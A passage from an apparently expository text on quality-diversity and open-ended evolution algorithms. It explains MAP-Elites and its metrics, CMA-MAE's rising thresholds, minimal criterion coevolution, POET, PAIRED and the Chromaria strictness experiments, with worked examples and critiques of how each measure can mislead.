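The designer chooses a quality score and a descriptor, then cuts each dimension of the descriptor into intervals. Two dimensions with ten intervals each make a map of 100 cells. The program then works as follows:

1. It generates some random candidates, evaluates them and puts each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the best.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the elite there.
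3. It evaluates the copy, which gives a quality score and a cell.
4. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the occupant has a lower quality score. Otherwise it discards the copy.
5. It returns to step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

Suppose a map of virtual creatures has three intervals for height and three for mass, and quality is the distance each creature travels. Five creatures arrive in this order.

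| Creature | Cell | Distance | Occupant of the cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | medium height, medium mass | 10 m | none | stored |
| One-legged hopper | tall, light | 2 m | none | stored |
| Worm | medium height, medium mass | 7 m | walker, 10 m | discarded |
| Solid block | short, heavy | 0 m | none | stored |
| Another hopper | tall, light | 3 m | hopper, 2 m | replaces the occupant |

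The program has discarded a worm that travels seven metres and kept a block that doesn't move. The map now holds three elites, and step 2 picks each as a parent a third of the time, so the block will have as many children as the walker. A survey, *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), reports that choosing parents equally often works surprisingly well.

In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), a new candidate must improve either the quality or the diversity of the grid to enter it. The block qualifies by improving diversity alone. The default rule is still in use. *DéjàQ* (2026), for example, applies it to evolve training problems for a language model.

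MAP-Elites is stricter than local competition in that its cells fix in advance which candidates compete. Under local competition, a creature competes with its 15 nearest neighbours, which may have very different bodies, especially early in a run. But MAP-Elites is more lenient in another way, because a motionless block needs only an empty cell to survive, and a large map may have many thousands of those. The same block would need exceptional novelty to survive local competition.

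### Measuring a map

Mouret and Clune scored each run on four measures. Nobody knew the best possible quality for each cell, so they used the best quality that any run of any method had found there and left out cells that no run had filled. Suppose four cells remain, where the best qualities found are 10, 5, 4 and 2, and a run has elites of quality 10, 1 and 1 in the first three and nothing in the last.

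| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global performance | the run's best quality divided by the best from any run | 10/10 = 1 |
| Coverage | the share of fillable cells that the run filled | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Global reliability | each elite's quality divided by its cell's record, averaged over all four cells, with an empty cell counting as zero | (1 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.36 |
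| Precision | the same average over only the cells the run filled | (1 + 0.2 + 0.25)/3 = 0.48 |

Many later papers use the QD-score instead, which is the sum of the elites' quality scores. It is 12 in the example.

Coverage does not account for quality. The QD-score does, but many poor elites can outweigh a few good ones. A map with 100 filled cells, each at quality 0.05, has a QD-score of 5.0, while a map with five filled cells, each at 0.9, has a score of 4.5. A designer who needs a quality of at least 0.5 would find nothing usable on the map with the higher score.

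The comparison also depends on where zero falls on the quality scale. If the designer subtracts 0.1 from every score, the full map's total falls to −5.0 and the nearly empty map's to 4.0, although no candidate has changed. In one image-generation task in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022), for example, a penalty pushed many quality scores below zero. MAP-Elites filled about 4.5% of the cells and had a QD-score of −937, worse than the zero an empty map would have scored.

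Using the average quality of the elites instead has the opposite fault. Adding a candidate of quality 0.8 to five at 0.9 lowers the average, even though the designer has one more good option. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) makes this objection and proposes a score that replaces the cells with a smooth measure of how well the candidates cover the descriptor space. It proves that adding a candidate never lowers this score and that the same candidate adds less to a larger collection than to a smaller one contained in it. Near-copies therefore add little to the score. But as the smoothing narrows, the score approaches the sum of the candidates' qualities, so many poor, scattered candidates can still produce a high score.

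Reporting coverage together with the number of elites above a stated quality level is safer, though someone has to choose the level. A test outside the archive also helps. *DEI* (2026) evolves programs that battle each other in a shared memory, and the score that decides their places on the map changes during the run. The paper therefore measures their quality separately, against a fixed set of human-written opponents.

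### The retina experiment

Mouret and Clune's main comparison used small neural networks that take an eight-pixel image as input and output whether the left and right halves both contain a pattern of interest. A network's quality is the percentage of the 256 possible images it classifies correctly. The two axes of the map were connection cost, which is the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections, and modularity, which is how far the network divides into separate parts. The program started with larger cells and subdivided them during the run, ending with 512 by 512 cells, or 262,144.

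Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with novelty search with local competition, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for quality, and random sampling. Each method had 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. For the other three methods, they recorded every candidate and afterwards kept the best in each cell, so that every method had a map to compare. The paper's main text gives the number of evaluations as 10,000, which could have filled less than 4% of the map. Its methods section lists 10,000 iterations in batches of 2,000, or about 20 million evaluations, which is more plausible.

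MAP-Elites scored significantly higher than the other methods on all four measures. It even found better single networks than the algorithm that searched only for the best network, probably because the task is deceptive and keeping varied networks helps a search get past dead ends. Its lead was much narrower on precision than on reliability.

Random sampling selects for neither quality nor novelty, but it came second on coverage, filling more cells than local competition, which selects for both. Mouret and Clune could not explain this and wanted to see it repeated with other settings. But if random networks can fill much of a map, a well-filled map is poor evidence that a search has found anything worthwhile. The evidence that MAP-Elites found worthwhile networks comes from its reliability and precision.

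Even these depend on how high a quality score a network can get without doing the task. A network that always answers "no" is right about every image that lacks a pattern on at least one side. It ignores its input, but it still has a positive quality score and adds to the QD-score of any map that includes it.

Coverage means even less when one candidate can fill several cells. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), each cell represents a class of sound, and a classifier rates each sound for every class. By default, a sound enters every cell that is empty or holds a lower-rated sound, so the first sound fills the whole map. When the researchers let each sound enter only the cell where its rating was highest, coverage reached only 57.4%, but the QD-score followed a similar course, so full coverage had added little.

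All of Mouret and Clune's results are provisional. They published the paper as an early draft because other researchers were already using the algorithm. They said they would redo every experiment and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about the algorithm's performance.

### Good for its kind, or just the best so far?

In the same paper's second experiment, MAP-Elites did worse on precision than the other algorithms. The candidates were simulated soft robots built from a block of 10 by 10 by 10 cubes. Each cube was empty or made of stiff bone, soft tissue or one of two kinds of muscle. Quality was the distance a robot covered in ten seconds. The map had 128 by 128 cells, and its axes were the percentage of bone and the percentage of cubes filled.

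MAP-Elites had significantly higher coverage and reliability than two other algorithms, one that selected for distance alone and one that selected for both distance and diversity. Its best robots were not significantly faster. In the cells it filled, its elites fell further short of the cell's record, on average, than the other algorithms' elites did in the cells they filled. Mouret and Clune think this is because the others used all their evaluations on a few cells, while MAP-Elites spread its evaluations over far more. The settings they list amount to about 1.4 million evaluations, or fewer than 90 per cell.

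They expect that longer runs would close the gap. This is plausible because most of the records that MAP-Elites runs missed were set by other MAP-Elites runs. The comparison also uses few runs, because only 5 to 8 of each method's 10 runs had finished in time. Still, it shows that when a map is large and the budget is limited, the best solution found so far can be far from good for its kind.

The maps kept many robots that an ordinary search would have thrown away. In one map, robots with about 75% of their cubes filled ranged from a fast, flexible two-legged robot that looked like a rabbit to a slow robot that looked like a turtle with a massive shell. A designer who wants to know how bone affects movement needs to see the slow one too.

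### The case for filling cells with anything

Poor elites may be worth keeping because a network that does badly in one cell can be an ancestor of one that does well in another. In the retina experiment, most elites had a parent from a nearby part of the map, and none of those sampled had one from more than halfway across. But when Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen elites, their lineages passed through many regions of the map, and all four went back to the same random network.

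Qian and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. One of their problems is to choose a limited number of items that are as valuable as possible together, such as a few sensor locations that cover a large area. Adding an item never reduces the value, but each one adds less as the set grows. They compared MAP-Elites, which had one cell for each number of items, to an algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring sets regardless of size. Both stored the same number of sets and mutated them in the same way.

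Qian and colleagues proved that MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value in an expected time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. On some instances, the quality-only algorithm needs exponential time to reach about half of the best possible value. A small set usually has a lower value than a large one, so in an overall ranking it tends to disappear before the search can build on it. MAP-Elites avoids this by keeping the best set of each size. The guarantee covers only the best candidate found, so other elites may be poor.

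Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, show that MAP-Elites can fill its whole map without the solutions having to be good. They study strings of n zeros and ones, where each cell holds strings with a particular number of ones. They prove that the expected time to fill every cell is at most of the order of n² log n, whatever the quality score is. This is because a string can reach the next cell by changing a single digit, and an empty cell accepts it regardless of quality.

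With 100 digits, there are 101 cells to fill, and n² log n is about 46,000, ignoring a constant factor. But the middle cell has about 10²⁹ possible strings. If only one of them is good and the quality score doesn't help locate it, the search may need exponential time to find it, so the map can be full long before its elites are good.

Selecting for quality can also make a map slower to fill. Suppose that quality is the number of ones in a string and each cell spans five values, with zero to four ones in the lowest cell and five to nine in the next. Selection soon puts a string with nine ones in the second cell. A mutation must then turn five of those ones into zeros at once to reach the lowest cell, whereas a worse elite with five ones would need to lose only one. Bossek and Sudholt prove that the expected time to fill this map grows exponentially as the cells widen, except in the trivial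 case of a single cell.

### What the elites have in common

The elites' genotypes become alike, which is one sign that competition inside cells is effective. A genotype is the list of numbers that specifies a candidate, and random genotypes are scattered over the whole space of possible lists. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argued that good candidates should occupy only a small part of that space, even if they behave differently. For example, every gait benefits from good balance, while robots can fail to walk in many different ways.

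Vassiliades and Mouret tested this idea on a mathematical function of 100 numbers, a simulated arm with 12 joints and a six-legged walking robot with 36 control parameters, using maps of 10,000 cells. In all three tasks, the distance from an elite to its nearest neighbour in genotype space shrank as the search went on. The average similarity between all pairs of elites rose steadily for the function and the arm, but stopped rising for the walking robot. They suggest that the robot's elites fall into several clusters, which would mean that quite different parameter settings can make it walk.

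They used the finding to design a better mutation. For an elite xᵢ, the program picks another elite xⱼ at random and produces

x′ = xᵢ + σ₁ · N(0, I) + σ₂ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) · N(0, 1)

The σ₁ term adds a small random change in every direction. The σ₂ term adds a random step along the line between the two elites, which is shorter when the elites are more alike. If good genotypes lie close together, a child on or near that line is more likely to be good.

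On the mathematical function, this operator reached a higher best quality after 10,000 evaluations than most of the alternatives did after 100,000. Coverage rose at the same rate with every operator, because the descriptor was two of the genotype's own numbers and any mutation could spread candidates along them. Coverage alone therefore would not have shown the improvement.

With the walking robot, the new operator filled about 7,270 cells with an average quality of 0.402. A variant that mutated only along the line filled about 5,480 with an average of 0.412, and the difference in quality was not significant. Multiplying cells by average quality gives rough QD-scores of 2,920 and 2,260. The new operator's lead comes entirely from filling more cells, but the extra cells hardly lowered the average. A high QD-score that depends on coverage therefore does not always mean that the archive is padded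 with poor solutions.

### Adding a floor or a rising threshold

A designer can make MAP-Elites reject bad candidates by setting a minimum quality for entry. Bossek and Sudholt describe a related field, evolutionary diversity optimisation, whose algorithms make a population as varied as possible while requiring every member to meet such a minimum.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis's algorithm, CMA-MAE, gives each cell its own acceptance threshold. Every threshold starts at the same minimum, min_f, and a candidate with quality f enters a cell only if f is above the cell's threshold t. The program then updates the threshold:

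t ← (1 − α) · t + α · f

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose min_f is 0.4 and α is 0.1. If a candidate of quality 0.2 arrives at an empty cell, the program rejects it. A candidate of quality 0.8 gets in and raises the threshold to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. A candidate of quality 0.6 then replaces the better one, because 0.6 is above 0.44, and the threshold rises to 0.456. *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) points out that a program using this method must therefore keep a separate record of the best candidate in each cell.

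CMA-MAE raises each cell's threshold slowly to guide the search, even though this can let a worse candidate replace a better one. Instead of picking elites at random, it draws candidates from around a moving point and shifts that point towards those that beat their thresholds by the most. Suppose five candidates of quality 100 land in the same cell, whose threshold starts at zero. If the threshold jumped to the occupant's quality, the candidates would beat it by 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the search would leave at once. With α at 0.5, they beat it by 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search has time to improve on a good region before it moves on.

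Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that their threshold is closely related to a minimal criterion, though theirs varies between cells and rises over time. Its initial value, min_f, determines how much it excludes at the start. If the designer sets min_f below every possible score, an empty cell again accepts any solution.

CMA-MAE had a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites in all five tasks where both ran. Fontaine and Nikolaidis divide the QD-score by the total number of cells, so dividing that result by coverage gives the average quality of the filled cells.

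| Task | MAP-Elites: coverage | MAP-Elites: QD-score | MAP-Elites: average of filled cells | CMA-MAE: coverage | CMA-MAE: QD-score | CMA-MAE: average of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth function (sphere) | 50.8% | 41.6 | 82.0 | 83.3% | 64.9 | 77.9 |
| Function with many peaks (Rastrigin) | 47.9% | 31.4 | 65.6 | 80.5% | 52.7 | 65.4 |
| Function with a plateau | 47.1% | 47.1 | 100.0 | 79.3% | 79.3 | 100.0 |
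| Robot arm | 74.1% | 71.4 | 96.4 | 79.2% | 79.0 | 99.7 |
| Generated faces | 19.4% | 12.9 | 66.2 | 25.1% | 17.7 | 70.5 |

On the three mathematical functions, the whole gain in QD-score came from coverage, and on the smooth one, the average quality of the filled cells fell. This may only mean that high quality is impossible in the additional cells. With the arm and the faces, both coverage and average quality rose. These results are weak evidence about what a quality floor does by itself, because CMA-MAE also generates its candidates differently from MAP-Elites.

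Coverage depends heavily on the rise in the threshold. With α at zero, the threshold stays at min_f for the whole run, and coverage of the smooth function was only 6%. When the threshold is fixed, nothing pushes this kind of search out of a region where quality is already high. Coverage was 83% with α at 0.01 and 44% with α at 1.

A less strict option is to let failures onto the map but breed from successes first. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) does this with a variant called MAP-Elites Success, which uses a pass-or-fail condition to record whether each candidate achieved the task. In the creature example, if success meant moving half a metre, the block would keep its cell but would no longer have as many children as the walker. According to the paper, the main difficulty is finding a success condition, a quality score and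 a descriptor that together produce a large and varied archive. This normally takes an expert, so the system generates many combinations automatically.

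## Can problems and solvers set the competence test for each other?

A designer who adds a minimal criterion to novelty search, or a quality floor to MAP-Elites, must decide in advance what counts as competent. In minimal criterion coevolution, two evolving populations largely determine the standard for each other. One population consists of problems, such as mazes, and the other of solvers, such as small neural networks that steer a robot. A maze may reproduce if at least one current solver can solve it, and a solver may reproduce if it can solve at least one current maze.

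In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) asked whether this rule could produce working, varied solvers without a behaviour descriptor or a novelty archive, neither of which natural evolution has. Minimal-criteria novelty search was also modelled on nature, but it kept the novelty score, whereas minimal criterion coevolution has no score that rewards difference. Variety can build up because a candidate that passes does not have to outperform the others.

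### One round of mazes and solvers

Suppose the program keeps each population in its own queue, with room for three mazes in one and four solvers in the other. The first members must already pass the competence test, because otherwise nothing could reproduce.

| Solver | Straight corridor | Maze with one turn | Maze with three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | solves | fails | fails |
| B | solves | solves | fails |
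| C | fails | solves | solves |
| D | solves | fails | fails |

All four solvers and all three mazes meet the criterion. One round could then go as follows:

1. The program makes mutated copies of some mazes. One copy has a fourth turn and another has no way out.
2. It runs the solvers in both. Solver C gets through the maze with four turns, which therefore joins the queue. Nobody solves the sealed maze, so the program discards it.
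3. The program makes mutated copies of some solvers and runs them in the mazes. A child of A that still gets through the corridor joins the queue. A child that spins on the spot solves nothing, so the program discards it.
4. Each queue now has one member too many, so the program removes the oldest.

Solver C earns nothing extra for handling the hardest maze, and A pays no penalty for managing only the corridor.

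The mutual criterion avoids a common failure of competitive coevolution because a maze with no way out produces no offspring. Competitive coevolution would reward mazes for defeating solvers, so such a maze would be the most successful. All solvers would fail it equally, and selection would have no basis for preferring one to another.

In Brant and Stanley's experiment, the mazes grew more complex during the run and the solvers still found ways through them. A single run produced a wide range of maze layouts and successful routes. Novelty search in one fixed maze can't produce such a range, because only the robots change.

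The variety of routes is weaker evidence than the variety of mazes, because different mazes force a robot to take different routes. A robot that always follows the left-hand wall would trace a new path in every maze without having learned anything new. A solver might even ignore its sensors and make a fixed series of turns that happens to fit one maze, which would make it a false pass, a candidate that meets the test without having the competence. Running the solvers in mazes not used in their evolution would expose such a candidate.

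The designer still chooses which mazes and solvers are possible. *Minimal criterion artist collective* (2022), which uses the method to generate images and music, similarly argues that the design of the creative medium matters more because the method needs no training data.

### Why would the mazes get harder?

Mutual solvability is a minimum requirement, and both populations can meet it trivially. If every maze were a straight corridor and every solver could only drive straight ahead, all of them could keep reproducing forever. The criterion does not favour harder mazes or more capable solvers.

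Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, conclude that complexity in this method can arise only through drift, meaning random change that selection does not favour. Drift can still produce much more complex mazes if the population starts from the simplest possible maze, which can change only by becoming more complex. Suppose each generation adds or removes one turn with equal probability, except that a maze with no turns can only gain one. After n generations, a line of mazes has about √(2n/π) turns on average, which is about 8 after 100 generations and 80 after 10,000, so ten times the complexity takes a hundred times as long.

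This simple model leaves out the solvers, which slow the process because mazes that none of them can solve yet are rejected, but mazes would grow faster if mutations added walls more often than they removed them. A rise in complexity is therefore poor evidence that the two populations are driving each other's improvement. The criterion ensures that at least one solver can solve each maze that joins the population, however complex it is. One capable solver can still qualify the hardest mazes while most of the others survive by solving corridors.

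Mazes of a fixed size also limit how far the process can go. On a 10-by-10 grid, a route that never revisits a square can cover at most 100 squares. A later version of the algorithm removes this limit by letting mazes expand without bound, but a larger maze is not necessarily harder. For example, a corridor of 1,000 squares requires no more steering skill than a corridor of ten.

### Limiting the use of easy mazes

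Another version, published in 2020, limits how many solvers can qualify by solving the same maze. Suppose there are 250 solvers and 50 mazes. Without a limit, all 250 could qualify by solving the same corridor. If the limit is five solvers per maze, at least 245 must solve other mazes to qualify.

This puts some pressure on the solvers. When the easy mazes are full, a new solver has to get through one that still has places, and harder mazes are more likely to have them. But it puts no similar pressure on the mazes, because each still needs only one solver. Fifty slightly different corridors would supply 250 places, so the whole population could qualify without learning to turn.

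In experiments, the limit kept the populations diverse without genome comparisons, which can also be used to stop one type from taking over. This result supports the limit as a remedy for crowding, but diversity figures alone can't show whether it also makes mazes harder.

Simulated ecosystems can produce a similar limit without a fixed number. In one, thousands of agents share a large grid, and an agent may reproduce if it keeps its energy above a threshold for a certain period. The resources that agents eat grow back mainly where some resources remain, so too many agents in one place can exhaust the supply. The test therefore becomes harder wherever many agents are passing it.

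Researchers have also applied minimal criterion coevolution to robots, with bodies and controllers as the two populations, and obtained increasingly complex bodies that could move. Success is obvious in a maze, but experimenters have to decide what counts as walking, and a crude definition is easy to satisfy if the body can change. Another experiment optimised a two-legged walker's body and controller together with no limits on the design, and produced an extremely tall walker that "solved" its course by falling over and landing near the exit.

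### POET: neither too hard nor too easy

POET also evolves problems and solvers together but changes how a problem qualifies. Wang and colleagues saw two weaknesses in the earlier method. Once a solver can get through a maze, nothing encourages it to do so more efficiently. The program also deletes a maze that is slightly too hard for every current solver, even if one could learn to solve it with a little training.

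Their problems were two-dimensional obstacle courses, and their solvers were neural networks that controlled a simulated two-legged walker. The search began with flat ground and a random network. Later courses could have gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground, and mutation changed these obstacles in small steps, for example by making the gaps wider. Each course had its own walker, and the program repeatedly did three things:

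1. It trained each walker on its own course.
2. It tried walkers on each other's courses, and replaced a course's walker if a visitor did better.
3. It mutated existing courses to create new ones.

For training, POET used an evolution strategy, which tests many slightly altered copies of a network and moves the original towards the alterations that scored well. It changes the network's parameters by

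Δθ = α · (1/(nσ)) · [E₁ε₁ + E₂ε₂ + … + Eₙεₙ]

Here θ is the list of parameters, εᵢ is the ith random alteration and Eᵢ is its score. The program tested n = 512 alterations per step, with σ setting their size and α setting how far the parameters move. This update gives POET the pressure to improve that minimal criterion coevolution lacks.

The transfers in the second step take a lot of computation. With 20 courses, trying every walker on every course takes 400 tests, and POET also tried each walker from another course after one step of training on the new course. PINSKY, a later adaptation to grid-based games, reduced the computation by leaving out that extra training.

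### The difficulty window

In POET, a course could produce new ones only after its walker scored at least 200, which usually meant the walker could reach the end. The program made 512 mutated courses at a time and tested the parent course's walker on each. A new course was eligible if that walker scored between 50 and 300. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved when a walker reached the end with a score of at least 230.

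Suppose the walker gets the following scores on four new courses and reaches the end of the first two, and no other walker does better. Minimal criterion coevolution and POET would then make different choices.

| New course | Walker's score | Minimal criterion coevolution | POET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost flat | 310 | accepts | rejects as too easy |
| Low stumps | 240 | accepts | eligible |
| Wider gaps | 120 | rejects | eligible |
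| Very wide gaps | 20 | rejects | rejects as too hard |

POET gains most from the course with wider gaps. The walker can't cross it yet, but gets far enough for training to seem worthwhile. The upper limit is less strict than it looks, because the course with low stumps is still eligible even though the walker has already solved it.

A score of 50 measures progress along a course, so it doesn't prove any skill at the new obstacle. If the first wide gap comes late, a walker can pass the test by walking up to it and stopping. As a second guard, a course can't produce others until its walker scores 200, though it keeps its place until newer courses replace it.

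The window also does little to test whether two courses differ in a way that matters. Every new course gets a new random seed, which changes the exact layout of its obstacles, so many courses could present nearly the same challenge and all fall within the window. Wang and colleagues give priority to the most novel of these courses in their outline of the algorithm, but in their account of the experiment they admit the lowest-scoring ones first. Ranking by novelty would favour unusual obstacles, while ranking by score would favour the hardest courses that passed, even if they were all alike.

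The designers still choose the numbers 50, 200 and 300. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) study the severity of such a test in its own right, using an artificial-life world called Chromaria.

### What POET's walkers learned

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same evolution strategy. They ran the training five times per course, for up to 16,000 steps per run, with a score of 230 as the threshold for success.

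| Course | Best score from five direct runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough hillsides | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Staircase with oversized steps | 24.0 |
| Mixed gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers usually learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle. One put a foot into the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out. The walkers stopped because the scoring rule awards points for moving forward but subtracts 100 for a fall. If a walker has a 10% chance of clearing a gap, trying raises its average score only if success earns more than 900 further points, almost four times the score needed to solve a whole course.

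These frozen walkers all scored below 50. POET would reject a new course, rather than train on it, if the parent course's walker did equally badly there. POET's walkers met similar obstacles in easier forms first, when an attempt was more likely to succeed.

The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the courses were ones it had already solved. A random set of equally difficult courses might include some that direct training could solve and POET could not. But the evolution strategy had already proved competent on an easier standard course with similar obstacles, so its failures were not simply due to weakness. Wang and colleagues also tried a control that built up to POET's challenges by a direct path, and it too failed on many of them. They found that transfers between courses were essential, which suggests that walkers gained from practising on several kinds of course at once.

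### When the window closes

A difficulty window can also stop a search. Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022), in *Watts*, describe a software framework for building and comparing systems like POET. When they ran POET with walkers that always respond the same way to the same situation, a walker quickly scored above the upper limit on flat ground but struggled to reach the lower limit on more complicated courses, so POET stopped adding the difficult courses it would normally introduce.

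The window works only if mutation can produce courses that are neither too easy nor too hard. A walker could score high on flat ground without having learned anything it could use elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues restored the expected behaviour by training walkers whose actions included some randomness.

PAIRED (2020) replaces the fixed window with a comparison between two solvers. A neural network builds mazes, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. Training rewards the builder and the antagonist for increasing the antagonist's lead, called regret, and rewards the protagonist for reducing it:

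regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Several turns | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Solvable, but too hard for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The builder therefore gains nothing from sealed mazes or from corridors that both solvers handle equally well. Dharna and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail test reveals little about how to change a problem, whereas regret also gives a direction for improvement. They report that PAIRED's solvers coped with unfamiliar mazes better than solvers trained on random mazes or on mazes built only to defeat them.

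But regret can't distinguish an impossible maze from one that neither solver has learned yet, so the builder again depends on the solvers' current abilities. The builder may also concentrate on weaknesses that nobody cares about. If the protagonist is bad at left turns, the builder can earn regret by producing maze after maze full of left turns. Dharna and colleagues note that optimising regret is also contrary to the original idea of a minimal criterion, which requires only passing.

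DeepMind's XLand system (2021) kept a minimum threshold for new tasks but considered several agents' results. Dharna and colleagues report that a single agent from that work solved 37 games it had never seen. Success on unfamiliar games is better evidence of competence than success on training tasks, because an agent and its training tasks may have adapted to each other.

Moving opponents can also set the test. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to chase a target while the target learned to escape. The researchers kept earlier escapers in a pool so that the chaser would not adapt only to the latest one. They also varied how close the chaser had to get for a catch. An escaper can wait and dodge at the last moment when this distance is short, while a longer distance favours wide circles. Changing the distance could therefore produce different kinds of escape without a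 novelty score.

The researchers then tested the chaser on targets that followed a wavy path and compared it with chasers trained on fixed patterns of target positions. In two of the tests, it caught the target before the first turn, while the others fell behind or took longer.

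## How strict should the competence test be?

A minimal criterion that is too lenient lets useless candidates reproduce, while one that is too strict eliminates candidates that fail now but could have had valuable descendants. Soros and colleagues observed both effects by running Chromaria, an artificial world, at several levels of strictness.

### A world with an adjustable test

Chromaria's creatures are flat, coloured shapes that move around a walled two-dimensional world. A neural network steers each creature using a compass and 100 colour sensors, half under the creature's body and half just ahead of it. The network can also trigger a planting attempt, which stops the creature for good. The program then compares the colours of the creature's body with those of the ground at that spot.

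When a creature tries to plant itself, the program sorts the pixels of its body and of the ground beneath it into eight colours and compares the share of each colour. The arrangement doesn't matter, so a body with blue and white stripes counts the same as one with a blue half and a white half. If the match is close enough, the creature's body becomes part of the ground, and it gets a child, which starts life on top of it. At first, creatures can plant only on the world's colourful border, but planted bodies gradually create more places. A creature that tries to plant in the wrong place, or never tries to, leaves no offspring.

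Creatures that pass join a queue of up to 100 parents and take turns to reproduce. A better match gives a creature no extra advantage, so the researchers could study strictness without interference from competition between creatures. They did 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions each, and each run took five to seven days. Every run began with the same creature, which could already plant.

To measure variety, they divided the possible body colours into 216 bins by their proportions of red, green and blue. Every 250 reproductions, they sorted the current parents into these bins. They counted how many bins a run filled in total and how many separate clusters the occupied bins formed at any one time, treating neighbouring occupied bins as one cluster.

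| Required match | Runs | Bins filled during a run (of 216) | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (strict) | 10 | 51 | 1.34 |
| 87.5% (moderate) | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| 75% (forgiving) | 10 | 216 | 8.59 |
| No test | 10 | 216 | 12.16 |

A low number of clusters can mean that the parents are alike, or that they are spread over so many bins that the bins all touch and form a single cluster. The number of bins filled helps to distinguish the two cases. Strict runs had few clusters because the creatures were alike, and their colours stayed close to the magenta and blue of the first creature. Moderate runs had only slightly more clusters but filled more than three times as many bins. Their parents were fairly similar at any one time, but the population moved through the range of colours over time.

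The creatures' behaviour followed a different order from their colours. In the strict runs, some learned to turn left at the edge between magenta and blue and then plant on a patch of white. In the moderate runs, bodies became more complex, which made the ground harder to read, and some creatures ignored its colours, moving in a smooth arc and planting when they faced a particular direction. The forgiving runs produced the widest range of behaviours, probably because the ground had many colours that were still easy to tell apart. The best setting therefore depends on whether the designer wants orderly change or as many behaviours as possible.

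### What happened without a test

When every creature could reproduce regardless of what it did, the world was chaotic at first and then stopped changing. Creatures that never planted had as many children as those that did, and eventually none tried to plant. Many crashed into walls. This happened in all ten runs.

Neither measure of colour revealed the collapse. The runs without a test filled all 216 bins, as the forgiving runs did, and had more clusters, which could easily be mistaken for richer variety. The difference showed only in the creatures' behaviour. With a test of any strictness, the share of creatures that planted successfully rose steadily and roughly doubled during the run, while without one it fell to zero. Full coverage can therefore mean either rich variety or chaos, at least when the descriptor leaves out the behaviour that matters.

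The share of candidates that pass is also a poor measure of strictness. Soros and colleagues point out that many creatures can pass even a very strict test. If the population and the ground all have nearly the same colours, a child that resembles its parent has little trouble finding a match. A designer who sees most candidates pass might conclude that the test is too easy, when it has already removed almost everything unusual.

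A stricter match also would not have closed the most obvious loophole in the test. A child starts on top of its parent, whose colours it largely shares, so it could have passed by planting at once. The designers therefore made every attempt in the first 25 ticks of a creature's life invalid. As described, this rule depends on time rather than distance, so it would not stop a creature that sat still for 25 ticks and then planted.

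The experiment covers one world, one starting creature and three thresholds, so it doesn't show which threshold would be best elsewhere. The strict runs may have been slow rather than permanently stuck, and Soros and colleagues suggest that a longer run could partly compensate for a strict test.

The runs with no test dropped both the 25-tick rule and the colour match, and creatures that never asked to plant still reproduced. The result therefore shows that this world needed some test, but not that the test had to involve colour. A rule requiring each creature to ask to plant would have removed the ones that took over.

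### A test that prey could pass by accident

In *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots*, Kachler and Miras (2023) also asked whether evolution needs an explicit criterion for reproduction. In each of ten runs, they simulated 30 spider-shaped robots in a walled arena, starting with 14 predators and 16 prey. The robots could already walk, and their evolved networks chose whether to steer left or right and which of two tags to display. A robot could see only opponents with the same tag as its own.

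A predator reproduced when it caught a prey. A prey reproduced when a predator died of hunger within a set distance of it and no other prey was closer. Two-thirds of new robots inherited a mutated copy of a parent's network, and the other third got a random one. If inheritance made no difference, about 66% of the predators that caught something should have had inherited networks. The actual figure was 72.5%, so selection had improved the predators somewhat. Among the prey that predators caught, 65% had inherited networks, so inheriting one gave almost no protection.

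Kachler and Miras conclude that improvement in their system depended on an explicit behavioural criterion. The evidence for this is limited because predators and prey differed in more than their criterion. The hungriest predators died first, while prey did not age, and Kachler and Miras acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this difference from that of the criterion.

The prey's criterion was also a poor test of escaping. A prey might be near a dying predator because it had skilfully kept just out of reach, or because it had failed to get away. Making the test stricter, for example by requiring the prey to be even closer, would not have made it a better test of skill, because strictness helps only if passing depends on the competence the designer wants.

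### Raising the threshold during a run

A threshold that suits the later part of a run may be impossible to meet at the start. Gomes (2012), in *Evolution of Self-Organising Behaviours with Novelty Search*, had this problem with a swarm of five robots that had to share one charging station. He tried fixed quality thresholds of 0.03, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20, on a scale where good swarms score close to 1, and evolution got started only with the lowest.

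Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2012), in *Progressive Minimal Criteria Novelty Search*, proposed a threshold that moves with the population. It starts at the lowest possible quality score, so every candidate passes. In each generation g, the program updates it as follows:
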